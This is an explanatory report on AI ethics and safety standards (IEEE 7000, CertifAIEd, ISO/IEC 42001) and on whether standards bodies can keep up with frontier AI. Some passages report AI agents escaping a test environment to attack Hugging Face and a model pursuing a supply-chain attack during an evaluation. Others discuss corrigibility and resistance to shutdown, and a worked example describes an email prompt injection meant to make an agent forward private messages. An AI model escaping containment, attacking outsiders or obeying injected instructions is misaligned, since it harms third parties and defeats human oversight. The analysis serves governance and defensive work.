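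## What do IEEE's AI standards ask of engineers?

Under IEEE 7000, the main IEEE standard on ethics in design, engineers are to find out what matters to the people a system will affect, turn the answers into testable requirements, and record their decisions. The standard does not set how safe the system must be. IEEE's work on AI ethics started in 2016 with bolder advice about AI that might surpass human abilities, but IEEE left that advice out of its 2019 book.

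### Early advice on superintelligence

*Ethically Aligned Design* is a book of recommendations, not a standard. Volunteers in the IEEE Global Initiative wrote it, releasing drafts in 2016 and 2017 and the first edition in 2019. By the second draft, the group had several hundred participants from six continents, according to IEEE.

IEEE's 2016 draft included a chapter on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks) and superintelligence (AI that far exceeds them). The drafters wanted potentially dangerous systems to be "safe by design", meaning that they would need no extra precautions if everything went to plan. An AI with strong incentives to manipulate its operators would fail this test, even if limits on its actions prevented it from doing so. Developers should still use containment, monitoring and tripwires, but only as a backup. In the attack on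 Hugging Face, for example, the test environment could no longer protect anyone else's computers once OpenAI's agents had escaped it.

The drafters also recommended that AI systems be corrigible. A corrigible system helps its operators shut it down or modify it, or at least does not resist. The drafters argued that such qualities would be hard to add late, and they cited the programming language C as a warning. Its designers chose a way of storing text that saved memory but left programs open to buffer overflow attacks, which were still among the most common and damaging attacks decades later.

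The drafters also said that organisations working on very capable and autonomous systems should set up review boards of impartial experts to follow each project from the start. Each organisation would decide in advance which events should trigger a special review, such as a system dramatically outperforming expectations, improving itself rapidly or failing to be corrigible. The drafters did not say how large a jump in performance should count. Neither ACM's Code nor UNESCO's Recommendation has such triggers. The drafters also asked for designs that would turn out well "regardless of the moral fortitude of the research team", whereas ACM's Code relies on professionals' consciences.

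The first edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* does not include the chapter. The editors explain in the acknowledgements that they omitted it "for timing reasons", and that it might appear later if IEEE accepted it after review. They left out chapters on autonomous weapons and extended reality for the same reason. The 2019 text still addresses control by calling on governments and industry to identify decisions that people should never delegate to AI. Its eight general principles are very broad. One is that the basis of an AI system's decision "should always be discoverable", which nobody can yet guarantee for a large neural network.

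Judging by the table of contents in ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the closest IEEE 7000 comes to the missing chapter is a two-page annex called "Control over AI systems". The annex is informative, so it offers guidance that a company need not follow to conform to the standard.

### Who wrote IEEE 7000

IEEE set up the project in 2016, and the working group had 43 members when it finished. The members were unpaid volunteers, as with all IEEE standards. According to Technology and Society, an IEEE magazine, they tested a 2018 draft in case studies, answered more than a thousand comments over three ballots, and won approval for the seventh draft on 16 June 2021. Individual experts voted in the ballots, whereas countries vote at ISO and IEC.

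ISO and IEC adopted IEEE 7000 in 2022 under a fast-track procedure, through their committee on software and systems engineering rather than their AI committee. The choice of committee reflects the standard's scope, which covers all kinds of products and services, including AI, and organisations of any size.

### From a value to a test

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to read its employees' email and write replies. Under IEEE 7000, the project team starts by describing how the agent will work, where the company will use it and whom it will affect. The team should include employees, the customers who write to them, and people mentioned in the messages, who have no contract with the company and may never learn that the agent exists, among those affected. It should also consider the company that supplies the underlying AI model, because that company's servers may process the messages.

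A specialist called a Value Lead guides the team. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) explains that this person knows both ethics and system development but is not "the person in charge of ethics", since managers and engineers share that responsibility. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the working group and Winkler was a member, so they know the method well and have an interest in its success.

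The team and representatives of the affected people then answer three questions, each from a different moral theory:

- Which human, social, economic or other values would the system help or harm if people used it at scale? (utilitarianism)
- What would it do to the character of the people affected in the long term? (virtue ethics)
- Which personal principles or priorities does it affect that team members think society should preserve? (duty ethics)

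If the culture where the system will operate has its own philosophical or spiritual tradition, the standard encourages a fourth question based on it. For the email agent, the team might answer the first question by listing faster replies and leaked secrets. On the second, they might worry that employees will stop reading their messages carefully. On the third, a team member might insist that people should know when a machine has written to them.

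Spiekermann and Winkler advise against starting from a ready-made list of values, because a list can narrow what people notice. In their example, students analysed a system for tracking older customers inside a fashion shop. Students who had read a list that included privacy named privacy as the main ethical challenge. Others, who had no list but visited the shop and talked to customers, found that helpfulness mattered most. However, the visit and conversations may explain this difference, rather than the lack of a list.

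The team groups the answers under core values, such as privacy, and the qualities that support or undermine each one. It then fills gaps from the law and from philosophical writing, since most people cannot list every aspect of privacy from memory. Executives and stakeholder representatives rank the groups by seven criteria. These include whether stakeholders agree that the system is good for society, whether the organisation avoids using people merely as a means, and whether leaders can accept responsibility for the ranking under their own principles. They must also consider existing ethical guidelines. In the shop, legal and political commitments could put privacy back above helpfulness, or at least high enough for the system to comply with the law.

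For each quality, the team next writes an "ethical value requirement", which can be technical or organisational. It asks what could prevent the company from meeting the requirement and designs a control against each threat. When the stakes are high, as with health or security, the team also estimates the likelihood of the threat and the damage it could do, and documents the risk that remains. A numbered chain in a document called the Value Register connects every control to the value it protects. One chain for the email agent might look like this:

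| Entry | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Core value | Privacy |
| Value quality | Messages stay among the people their senders meant to read them |
| Ethical value requirement | The agent must not disclose a message to anyone else unless the mailbox owner approves |
| Threat | An outsider sends an email with hidden instructions to forward the owner's messages |
| Control | Separate software holds whatever the agent writes until the owner approves the text and the recipients |
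| Test | Testers send 1,000 emails with hidden instructions, and the agent discloses nothing without approval |

The testers should try several routes, since an agent might also leak a message through a calendar invitation or a web link. Even a perfect score would leave some doubt. An agent that leaked in 3 out of 1,000 such attacks would still pass the whole test about one time in 20, and a company that used it and received 10,000 hostile emails a year could suffer about 30 leaks in that time. Real attackers may also invent methods that the testers did not think of.

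Some of the work is organisational. Employees who have to approve 200 drafts a day will stop reading them, so the company needs to give them enough time or fewer drafts. Spiekermann and Winkler make a similar point about the fashion shop, where a button for summoning help is useless without enough staff to respond.

The team chose the test's threshold of zero leaks in 1,000 attempts. Spiekermann and Winkler recommend precise, testable thresholds where possible, but under IEEE 7000 each team sets its own, so another company could accept ten leaks for the same kind of agent.

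### Transparency, bias and failure

Other standards in the 7000 series deal with narrower subjects. IEEE 7001 is about transparency, which it grades by audience because different people need different information, and a company could serve one audience well and another badly. An employee may only want to know why the email agent gave a customer a refund, while an investigator looking into a leak would need a log of the messages the agent read, the instructions it received and the actions it took.

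IEEE 7003-2024 covers bias in algorithms. If the company's recruiters used the email agent to sort job applications, engineers could test it with applications that differed only in the applicant's name and compare how it ranked them. They would still have to decide how large a difference in ranking was acceptable, and that can vary by country, as British and American discrimination rules show.

IEEE 7009 addresses fail-safe design, in which the rest of a system should move to a safe state when part of it breaks. A fail-safe email agent, for example, would stop sending messages if its approval software crashed, instead of sending them unchecked. But stopping dead could be the most dangerous option for a self-driving car on a motorway, so engineers have to work out the safe state for each system. Fail-safe design is harder when the fault lies in the AI's own behaviour, because the system may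 appear to be working normally.

### Projects on large language models

The IEEE Computer Society has several newer projects on large language models, the type of AI behind most chatbots and agents. IEEE Computer Society's *Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee* lists these among its current work:

- P3419, a standard for evaluating large language models;
- P3394, a standard interface for agents based on them;
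- P3396, a recommended practice for defining and evaluating AI risk, safety, trustworthiness and responsibility;
- P2863, a recommended practice for governing AI within an organisation.

The letter P marks a project. In IEEE's terms, a recommended practice is weaker than a standard because it describes what users should do rather than what they must do to conform.

P3394 would be a connection standard, like Wi-Fi, so it is the most likely of the four to spread without outside pressure. Roberts and Ziosi found little demand for such standards in advanced AI, but demand could grow as agents from different developers start to interact.

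P3419 could matter more for safety. Developers often run their own tests under their own conditions, which makes the results hard to compare. A common method would let a customer or regulator compare two models fairly, but someone would still have to set a pass mark, and developers would need a reason to accept it.

### Who gets a CertifAIEd mark

IEEE also runs a certification programme called CertifAIEd, with one certificate for people and another for products. The personal certificate covers training in responsible AI and IEEE's ethical criteria, according to ADMIN Magazine's *IEEE Offers Two AI Ethics Certifications*. It does not assess the products of the holder's employer.

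IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd* lists transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy as the areas a product assessment covers. After a company's preliminary assessment, assessors authorised by IEEE examine the product independently. The mark therefore applies to a particular AI system, unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers how an organisation manages AI. None of the four areas deals specifically with the dangers described in the 2016 chapter, such as an AI that resists shutdown. A model could in principle do well on all four and still be able to help someone attack a power grid.

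In November 2024, IEEE announced a specification that addresses safety more directly. It grades systems on six principles, including human oversight and "technical robustness and safety", instead of giving a single pass or fail, according to the IEEE Standards Association. Buyers learn more from grades than from a pass, but a company can still sell a product with a poor safety grade unless the buyer or the law sets a minimum.

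The newest part of the programme certifies AI products for children, such as smart toys and tutoring software. It combines IEEE 7000 with IEEE 2089, a standard for digital services suited to a child's age. Assessors test the finished product, and the company must keep showing that it complies as the product changes. This ongoing requirement suits AI well, because an update to the underlying model can change a product overnight. The first certificate went to d-AI-logue, an educational platform from the Greek public research centre NCSR Demokritos, in October 2026, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *Responsible AI for Children*.

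IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE Standards Commitment to Advancing AI Governance Includes Impactful Contributions* (2025), IEEE's main announcement about its AI work, promotes CertifAIEd and a portfolio of more than 100 AI-related standards but does not name any certified company. This is weak evidence that the frontier developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have not sought certification, although IEEE would have had good reason to advertise such a customer.

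### What the case studies found

*Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) describes four case studies that tested the method behind IEEE 7000. In one, innovation management students examined the platform of a telemedicine start-up in Vienna and identified 54 ways it could violate people's values and 63 values it could promote. Across three case studies, participants named an average of 16 to 19 values each. The paper reports that the method detected ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development and produced more product ideas.

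These numbers show that people think of more problems when they answer structured questions about ethics, but they don't measure how serious the problems were, how many the companies fixed, or whether users were better off. A team that listed 50 minor harms and missed one catastrophic one would score well. People who helped create the method also ran or supervised much of the research, so an independent trial that followed finished products would be better evidence.

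The findings on how much money and work the method requires are more persuasive, because its promoters had little reason to exaggerate them. At the telemedicine company, managers had already settled the business purpose and were reluctant to change it after the ethical analysis. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, said the method would bring an "80–85% change in terms of how you design a system", but that he would "definitely use it again". Spiekermann and Winkler warn that a company applying the method to an existing product must invest heavily and often has to change its architecture. It may also have to drop suppliers that refuse access to their systems, and sometimes build a replacement itself. They don't estimate how much money or how many working hours any of this would take.

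The company with the email agent would have particular trouble getting the access it needs from its supplier. If it rents a frontier model over the internet, it can test the model's answers but normally can't inspect the training data or the model's internal workings. A small customer has little power to demand more. The company could choose another supplier, build its own model at great expense, or accept that it can't inspect these things and record that.

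### A dangerous system with good records

A company can follow IEEE 7000 carefully and still build something dangerous. The company chooses which stakeholders to consult and sets its own thresholds, and its leaders judge the ranking of values partly by their own principles. According to IEEE's *Standard Model Process for Addressing Ethical Concerns during System Design* (2021), conforming projects balance limits on time and budget against long-term values, so a tight deadline could outweigh those values. ISO/IEC/IEEE warn that IEEE standards "do not guarantee or ensure safety" and that following one does not amount to complying with the law.

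The problem is worse for a frontier model than for the email agent because a general-purpose model has no single context of use to start from, which is also a problem for UNESCO's impact assessments. The developer could define the context as "a model for any lawful purpose" and consult representatives of the public, but their answers would probably be too general to guide the design. To cover events like the Hugging Face attack, the developer could also treat its own training and testing as a context of use and analyse what an escaping agent might do, but it would have to think of doing this itself.

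Defenders of the process can reply that it leaves evidence. Suppose the company decides that approving every draft takes too long, and starts holding only messages to outside addresses for approval. The agent later sends a manager's medical details to the whole office. Without a record, the company could claim that nobody had foreseen such a leak. If the Value Register listed the threat, the rejected control and the reason for rejecting it, an investigator could see that the company knew of the danger and accepted it to save time. Engineers could also find the decision quickly and reverse it.

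This is an advantage over a code of ethics, which leaves no record of how a professional weighed its principles. But the advantage depends on the record being candid, and a company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to keep its entries vague. Outsiders also need to be able to read the register, and IEEE can't make a company hand it over, so after an accident a court or regulator would have to demand it. A record helps most when people can learn from one failure before the next. It would be of little use after an irreversible release, such as the publication of a dangerous model's weights, unless someone with the power to stop the release had read it beforehand.

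## What does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate show about an AI developer?

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an outside auditor has examined how a developer manages its AI and found that it meets the standard, but it does not show that any particular model is safe. The standard matters for frontier AI because Anthropic, a leading developer, announced its certification in January 2025. Certification also lets an outsider see the kind of internal record that IEEE 7000 leaves with the company, though often only after the company has released the model.

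### The seven clauses

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. ISO's standards for quality and information security use the same clause titles and much of the same wording, so a company that already follows one of them can extend its procedures to AI.

- Clause 4 (context): the company decides which of its activities the system covers and whose expectations it will address.
- Clause 5 (leadership): top managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities.
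- Clause 6 (planning): the company sets criteria for acceptable risk, assesses risks and impacts, and plans what to do about them.
- Clause 7 (support): it provides money, competent staff and properly controlled documents.
- Clause 8 (operation): it carries out the plans and repeats the assessments at planned intervals or when significant changes are coming.
- Clause 9 (evaluation): it monitors the results, audits itself and reports to top managers.
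- Clause 10 (improvement): it corrects failures and looks for their causes.

Clause 6 is the most important clause for dangerous models. When a company assesses a risk, it has to consider the consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself. The impact assessment must cover foreseeable misuse, so a developer can't ignore hacking just because it intended its model for accounting. But the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and managers it designates approve any remaining risk without a vote by the people who would be harmed.

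### Choosing the controls

Annex A lists 38 controls (measures that maintain or change a risk) under nine headings that range from data to suppliers. One control is a process for recording where training data came from, and another is a plan for telling users about incidents. A company does not have to use all of them and can also design its own (ISO/IEC, 2023).

The company uses its risk assessment to decide which controls it needs, then compares them with Annex A to check that it has not missed any. It then produces a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies what the company has included and left out. For example, a clinic that buys finished software might leave out the control on acquiring training data. A company can justify an exclusion by showing that its risk assessment found the control unnecessary, or that no outside rule requires it. An auditor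 can challenge a weak justification, but a company that assesses its risks leniently will still find fewer controls necessary.

Annex B gives guidance on each control in Annex A, and the guidance is often more demanding than the control itself. For example, one control calls for a process for reporting concerns about the company's role in an AI system. Under the guidance, staff should be able to report confidentially or anonymously, qualified people should have the power to investigate, and those who report should be protected from reprisals. These measures would help an engineer who wanted to follow ACM's Code and report a dangerous release. However, the company only has to consider the guidance, and it does not have to explain in the statement of applicability why it left any of it out.

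### The companion standards

ISO/IEC 42001 gives little instruction on how to assess risk. Its notes refer companies to ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on managing AI risk, including how much risk to accept. ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), covers how to assess effects on people and societies, when to do so during a system's life, and what to record. A developer could use both guidance documents to prepare for certification.

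ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the firms that audit and certify AI management systems. These firms need specialist knowledge, because an auditor whose experience is in factories may not notice that a developer's safety test was too easy.

None of these documents provides a common way to measure how dangerous a model is. White's *The interplay between AI standards, regulations* reports that Luis Aranda, an economist at the OECD, told a 2026 summit that standards describe what good looks like but "don't tell you how to measure good". But ISO/IEC 42001 largely leaves each company to define for itself what counts as good.

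### How an audit works

A company decides which parts of its business a certificate will cover, because the standard lets it set the boundaries of its own management system, according to the sample published by iTeh Standards. If the system covers only part of the company, "top management" means the people who run that part. Salesforce, a business software company, obtained a certificate for three products, Agentforce, Einstein and Slack AI. A frontier developer could likewise certify the division that sells its chatbot and leave out the one that trains and tests new models. The certificate would then not cover a model's escape during testing, like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

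Next, the company chooses and pays a certifying body. Before the auditors arrive, the company may check itself. ISOQAR's *ISO 42001 2023 Gap Analysis Controls* (2025) is a checklist for this, with columns for the gap, the person who will close it and the target date. ISOQAR warns that the checklist has no official standing.

The audit has two stages. Auditors begin with documents, and the statement of applicability is among the first they read, according to CertPro's *ISO 42001 Controls List*. In the second stage, they interview staff and examine a sample of the work. They might follow a few models from risk assessment through test results to release approval, then ask the engineers whether they use the written procedure.

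*ISO 42001 for Internal Auditors*, a vendor's guide, recommends checking whether the company has defined an "AI incident", because without a definition its incident log will be empty. An auditor who didn't check could mistake the empty log for a good safety record.

When auditors find that the company has not met a requirement, they record a nonconformity. A missing signature on one form would normally be minor. Never having carried out an internal audit would be major, and the company would have to fix this before it could receive a certificate. Certificates last three years, with a surveillance audit each year, according to *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI Management System)*, an anonymous reference page. This is the usual cycle for ISO management standards. Surveillance audits are shorter than the first audit and cover only part of the system.

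The developer pays the certifying firm, so a strict firm risks losing the client to a more lenient one. Accreditation is supposed to limit this problem. The accreditation body checks that the certifying firm is competent and impartial, reviews some of its files and watches some of its auditors at work. It can withdraw accreditation from a careless firm, but only if it notices the carelessness. It does not repeat the audit of the developer or test any models.

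### Which developers have one

Roberts and Ziosi found no public dataset that shows who has adopted which standards, so the best evidence comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate on 13 January 2025 and called itself one of the first frontier developers to get one. Schellman Compliance, which the ANSI National Accreditation Board had accredited, issued the certificate. The announcement gives the scope only as "our AI management system", without naming any models or departments, and refers readers to the company's Trust Center for the certificate. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) also records Anthropic under ISO/IEC 42001, in an entry dated 21 October 2025.

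OpenAI does not list ISO/IEC 42001 among its certificates. Its *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, lists ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, ISO/IEC 27701 for privacy, and a separate audit of its security controls. Its *Trust Portal* adds two more ISO standards on cloud security and privacy. OpenAI wrote these pages to reassure business customers and would have good reason to mention an AI management certificate, so it probably does not hold one. The certificates it does list cover how it protects data, not what its models can do.

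Anthropic described its certificate as "independent validation" that it had a comprehensive framework for identifying and reducing risks. Its models have since hacked other organisations during testing, as the company revealed. This shows that a developer can obtain the certificate and later fail to contain a test. It does not prove a breach of ISO/IEC 42001, because the standard does not guarantee that incidents will never happen. OpenAI had a similar failure, apparently without the certificate, but two companies are too few to tell whether certification makes such failures rarer.

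### A model that can hack

Suppose a certified developer plans to release a new model next month. Its testers discover that the model can find unknown flaws in widely used server software and write working attacks with little help. The certificate covers model development, and the company has not excluded any of the relevant controls. At the next audit, the auditor could ask for the following:

| What the developer must do | Where the duty comes from | What the auditor would ask to see |
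|---|---|---|
| Assess the risk of the new model | Clauses 6.1.2 and 8.2 | A dated assessment that takes account of the test results |
| Assess harm to people and societies, including from misuse | Clauses 6.1.4 and 8.4 | The impact assessment, and signs that it informed the risk assessment |
| Compare the risk with the company's criteria | Clauses 6.1.1 and 6.1.2 | The criteria, and the date the company last changed them |
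| Reduce the risk and check that the measures work | Clauses 6.1.3 and 8.3 | The plan, tests of the safeguards, and a manager's approval of the remaining risk |
| Meet the company's own requirements before release | Control A.6.2.5 | The release criteria and the signatures |
| Plan how to tell users about incidents | Control A.8.4 | The communication plan |

The company could cancel the release, give the model only to security firms it had vetted, or release it to everyone with a filter that blocks requests for help with attacks. Any of these choices could satisfy the standard if the company followed its procedures and the right manager accepted the remaining risk. The auditor would check whether the company had tested the filter, but ISO/IEC 42001 does not specify how many of these requests a filter must block.

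A less scrupulous company might raise its limit for acceptable risk until the model's risk fell below it. The auditor would have grounds to object, because the standard requires a risk assessment process that can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results" when repeated. But the standard does not prohibit a company from revising its criteria, and a well-documented revision might pass.

Clause 10.2, on corrective action, applies when a company fails to meet a requirement, not merely because the model is dangerous. If an executive released the model without the necessary signatures, the company would have to deal with the consequences, find the cause, look for similar cases and check that its correction had worked. If everyone had signed, the company might have nothing to correct under the clause, even if criminals then used the model to shut down a hospital.

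Nothing in the standard requires the developer to stop developing or deploying a system. The closest passage, in Annex B, says that if a system fails the company's own evaluation criteria, the company should "reconsider or manage" the deficiencies, and managing them can mean going ahead. NIST, the US government's standards institute, is more explicit in its framework for AI risk, which includes a decision on whether development or deployment should proceed. In a table comparing its framework with the final draft of 42001, NIST matches this decision only to items in Annex B, and to none of the main clauses.

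A limit on hacking ability would be irrelevant to almost everyone who uses ISO/IEC 42001, which is a practical reason for not setting one. The standard is for any organisation that provides or uses AI, whatever its size, so the same text has to suit a frontier developer and a clinic with scheduling software. It leaves even ordinary performance targets to the company. For example, Annex B mentions the F1 score, which combines two kinds of classification error, and lets the company choose the value its system should reach.

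A developer can supply the missing limits itself by adopting the thresholds in its safety framework as its risk criteria. An auditor could then check whether the developer had kept to those thresholds, which outsiders usually can't do. However, the developer could still change the framework.

The timing of audits is a more serious weakness. If the company released the model in March and the surveillance audit took place in October, the auditor would read the risk assessment seven months too late to influence the decision. The auditor might not read it at all. An auditor who picked three of the year's 12 releases at random would have a 75% chance of missing this one, though a good auditor would pick the riskiest. And if the model had attacked someone during testing, the records might be incomplete. Control A.6.2.8 lets a company decide when to keep event logs, provided it keeps them at least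 while the system is "in use", and a developer could argue that a model still being tested is not yet in use.

### What a stricter rule would need

Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 can reply that others should set the limits, and that any limit would depend on the kind of organisation the standard creates. Suppose a government banned the release of models that scored above a certain level on a hacking test. Each developer would need competent people to run the test, a reliable record of the result, a manager with the authority to hold the release, and a way to find out what went wrong if a dangerous model was released anyway. A developer that really follows ISO/IEC 42001 already has most of this, so the government could concentrate on choosing the test and the limit. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach, requiring providers of high-risk AI systems both to have a quality-management system and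 to meet specific rules for their products.

There is also a case for certifying the organisation instead of the model. Some experts interviewed by Roberts and Ziosi pointed out that large language models change constantly, so a certificate for one version might soon lose its value. A certificate for the organisation remains relevant through several versions if the company keeps following the same procedures.

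These are good arguments for requiring a management system, but weaker ones for relying on the certificate alone. The hypothetical ban would work because the government could demand the test results and punish a company that ignored them. An auditor can refuse or withdraw a certificate, but has no power to stop a release. Customers can ask to see the developer's risk criteria and statement of applicability, which would show far more than the certificate about how it would handle the hacking model. The developer may decline, since the standard requires it to make its AI policy and controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate".

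## Can formal standards bodies keep up with frontier AI?

Formal standards bodies can keep up with the slow-moving parts of AI governance, such as rules on who in a company must approve a release. But they struggle with tests and limits for dangerous capabilities, which may be out of date before a committee agrees on them. Roberts and Ziosi reached a similar conclusion in 2025 after interviewing people who write standards, people who use them, and people at newer organisations that compete with the formal bodies.

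### Four problems with standards on fairness

The interviews centred on standards to reduce harmful bias in large language models. Researchers already had good methods for older AI systems that sort people or things into categories. If software picks applicants for interview, an auditor can compare the rates at which it picks people from each group. A language model writes text for many purposes, so there is often nothing so simple to count. Its developer also updates it frequently, and any bias in the model passes into the products that other companies build on it. ISO/IEC TS 12791, the specification on unwanted bias, came out in 2024, after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but does not focus on language models.

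Interviewees described four problems, the first of which was low adoption. ISO/IEC 42001 is in use, but most international AI standards are not. Interviewees blamed a lack of incentives and the number of similar documents from industry groups and government institutes, which overwhelmed companies. Developers can also pick the least demanding of these documents.

The second problem was questions of value. Committee members have to put their objections in technical terms, even if they disagree about what is fair. One interviewee said committees concentrate on what counts as a proper procedure and don't address the ethical question. Others were more hopeful and thought a standard could give general technical guidance without taking an ethical position.

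The third problem was that civil society groups, small companies and poorer countries often lack the money and time to take part. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process, so someone who joins at the start of a fast project might be ready to contribute only as it ends. Delegates from poorer countries often abstain from votes. Some large technology companies, by contrast, can afford to place experts on several national committees at once.

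Interviewees also mentioned the absence of OpenAI and several other developers, which may be ending. *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) advised the US government on a future standard for testing and evaluating AI. It came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit that OpenAI co-founded. An Anthropic employee spoke at a standards conference in July 2026, according to ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026). But comments and speeches take far less effort than years of committee work, and they give a developer less influence over the final wording.

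The last problem was slow progress, which attempts to broaden participation had made worse. New members who could not attend regularly joined discussions late and reopened points on which the others had nearly agreed. Some did not understand the procedures. A committee therefore has to trade off including more people against finishing sooner, unless somebody pays for newcomers' training and time.

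Roberts and Ziosi chose their interviewees for variety, so the study cannot show how common each opinion is. They also caution that fairness does not represent every issue in advanced AI. Dangerous capabilities are easier to standardise in that almost everyone agrees a model should not help criminals attack a hospital, although people still disagree about how much risk to accept. But these capabilities are also harder to standardise because tests of whether an AI agent can escape its operators are new, whereas fairness is a relatively mature subject with decades of law behind it.

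### How far AI could move during a project

One way to measure AI progress is by the length of the tasks a model can complete alone, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that this length had been doubling every few months in its own narrow set of cyber tasks, and that the doubling time had shortened.

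The table shows how long a task models could complete by the end of ISO projects of the usual lengths, assuming they can complete a one-hour task when the committee starts work and that this length doubles every four months.

| Length of project | Doublings | Growth in task length | Task length at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 4.5 | about 23 times | about 23 hours |
| 24 months | 6 | 64 times | 64 hours |
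| 36 months | 9 | 512 times | 512 hours, or about 13 working weeks |

This is an extrapolation, and small changes in the assumed doubling time change the result greatly. If task length doubled every six months, it would grow eightfold over 18 months and 64-fold over 36. The longest measurements are also unreliable, because the best models are becoming too capable for the tasks researchers use to test them. ISO reviews its standards every five years. If task length kept doubling every four months through a 36-month project and up to the first review, it would grow almost 17 million times, and the one-hour task would become about 8,000 years of full-time work. That figure is too speculative to plan on, but even a much slower trend would leave a detailed standard far behind.

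The table also makes committees look slower than they have to be, because they can update a draft until the final vote. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 appeared less than three months before publication, so in principle the published text could have been less than one doubling old. But a late change can upset an agreement that took a year to reach. The bigger difficulty is that the text normally stays the same for years after publication.

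A standard can last longer if its wording allows for models to improve. A rule that developers must test models on tasks of up to eight hours could become too weak within months. Requiring tests on the longest tasks the model can complete would remain relevant, but it would be harder for an auditor to check, because the developer could argue about which tasks those were.

The delay is already a practical problem for AI agents. *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST’s AI Initiatives* (Schlenoff, 2026) places the shift to agents in 2024 and 2025. NIST, where Schlenoff heads the division responsible for AI standards, helped start a programme on agent standards in February 2026. In slides from July, Schlenoff still reported that agents had no consensus standards, and described governance designed for older predictive systems as "brittle" when applied to agents.

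### Leaving the details to faster institutions

Roberts and Ziosi considered three responses. One was to let newer groups replace the formal bodies, as happened with the Internet. ISO tried to write Internet standards but had little success, because support went to the newer Internet Engineering Task Force. But safety rules, unlike network protocols, seldom spread without outside pressure. Formal bodies could supply some of that pressure through their certification schemes and close relations with governments. The second response was to speed up existing procedures. Roberts and Ziosi thought this would weaken the search for consensus and still leave the formal bodies slower than their rivals.

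They preferred a division of labour. Formal bodies would standardise "trailing-edge" matters, meaning established problems and general management practices. Industry groups and government institutes would write the "leading-edge" details, such as tests for a new capability, and would partner with the formal bodies so that their documents fitted together.

This proposal makes sense for much of what a developer has to do. A company should record who approved a release and protect staff who report a danger, however long its model can work alone. But less is settled than the proposal implies. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the field lacks a stable scientific consensus, and emerging frontier safety practices often conflict with established risk management and may even undermine it. A committee that standardised those practices today could give a mistake official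 standing for at least five years, and perhaps permanently.

The faster institutions have weaknesses too. AISI can publish a finding when it is ready, without a vote of national bodies, but it relies on voluntary agreements with developers to get early access to models. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites reports from September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. AISI wrote that month that, by Anthropic's own account, the company's Mythos 5.1 model was not available to organisations in other countries. In October, the British AI minister said AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not list them all. If a standard had required AISI to test models before release, Anthropic could not have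 met it for Mythos 5.1 at that time.

Technical skill does not guarantee safe testing either. During a routine evaluation of hacking ability, AISI discovered that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It disclosed the incident and later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, an attack on software that other people rely on. AISI's openness should help other testers avoid the same failure. The incident is also a reason to have outsiders review an institute's methods before a standard requires every developer to use them.

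An industry group that writes the details of a test may have more power than the committee responsible for the standard, because those details largely determine which models pass. Unlike a formal body, which has to give objectors a hearing and a right of appeal, a consortium can decide for itself how to treat them. Roberts and Ziosi found that two industry groups, MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, had formal links to the ISO and IEC committee on AI, while the committee's relations with government AI institutes appeared weak. Stronger links with those institutes would help, since they don't sell the models they test.

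### Safety frameworks and risk-management standards

Developers' own safety frameworks are among the fastest-changing documents in the field, and developers can revise them at any time. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with several risk-management standards. It mainly uses ISO 31000, which is for any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI.

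| Subject | Risk-management standards | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | A broad search for causes, outcomes and gaps in knowledge | Mostly a fixed list, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Thresholds | Criteria based on the likelihood and consequences of harm | Levels of capability, often described through a scenario |
| Risk tolerance | Reasons for the chosen criteria, and numbers in some industries | Few reasons and hardly any numbers |
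| Safeguards | General options, a plan and a check on the remaining risk | Specific measures, such as misuse filters and staged release |
| Stopping | A range of responses, with no fixed trigger | In some cases, thresholds for halting development or withholding a model |

The difference in risk tolerance is clearest in comparison with aviation. US guidance on aircraft design limits failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. Aircraft engineers can estimate such rates because they have long records of how parts fail. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes. ANSI reports that speakers at the July 2026 conference considered how capability thresholds and threat modelling (working out how an attacker might use a model) could stand in for the missing data.

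For the hacking model in the previous section, a safety framework can set a threshold for hacking ability and require stronger safeguards once a model reaches it, which gives engineers a clear signal. But knowing that the model completed 60 of 100 hacking tasks in a test is not enough to predict how many hospitals would lose their computer systems after its release. That also depends on how many criminals gain access, how well the filters work and how quickly hospitals repair their software.

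Risk-management standards call for estimates of the likelihood and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues found that frameworks rarely explain how test results lead to such estimates. It is also unclear whether the same level represents the same risk in different fields. If a developer's "high" level for hacking represents ten times the danger of its "high" level for biology, the company could spend its safety budget in the wrong place without noticing.

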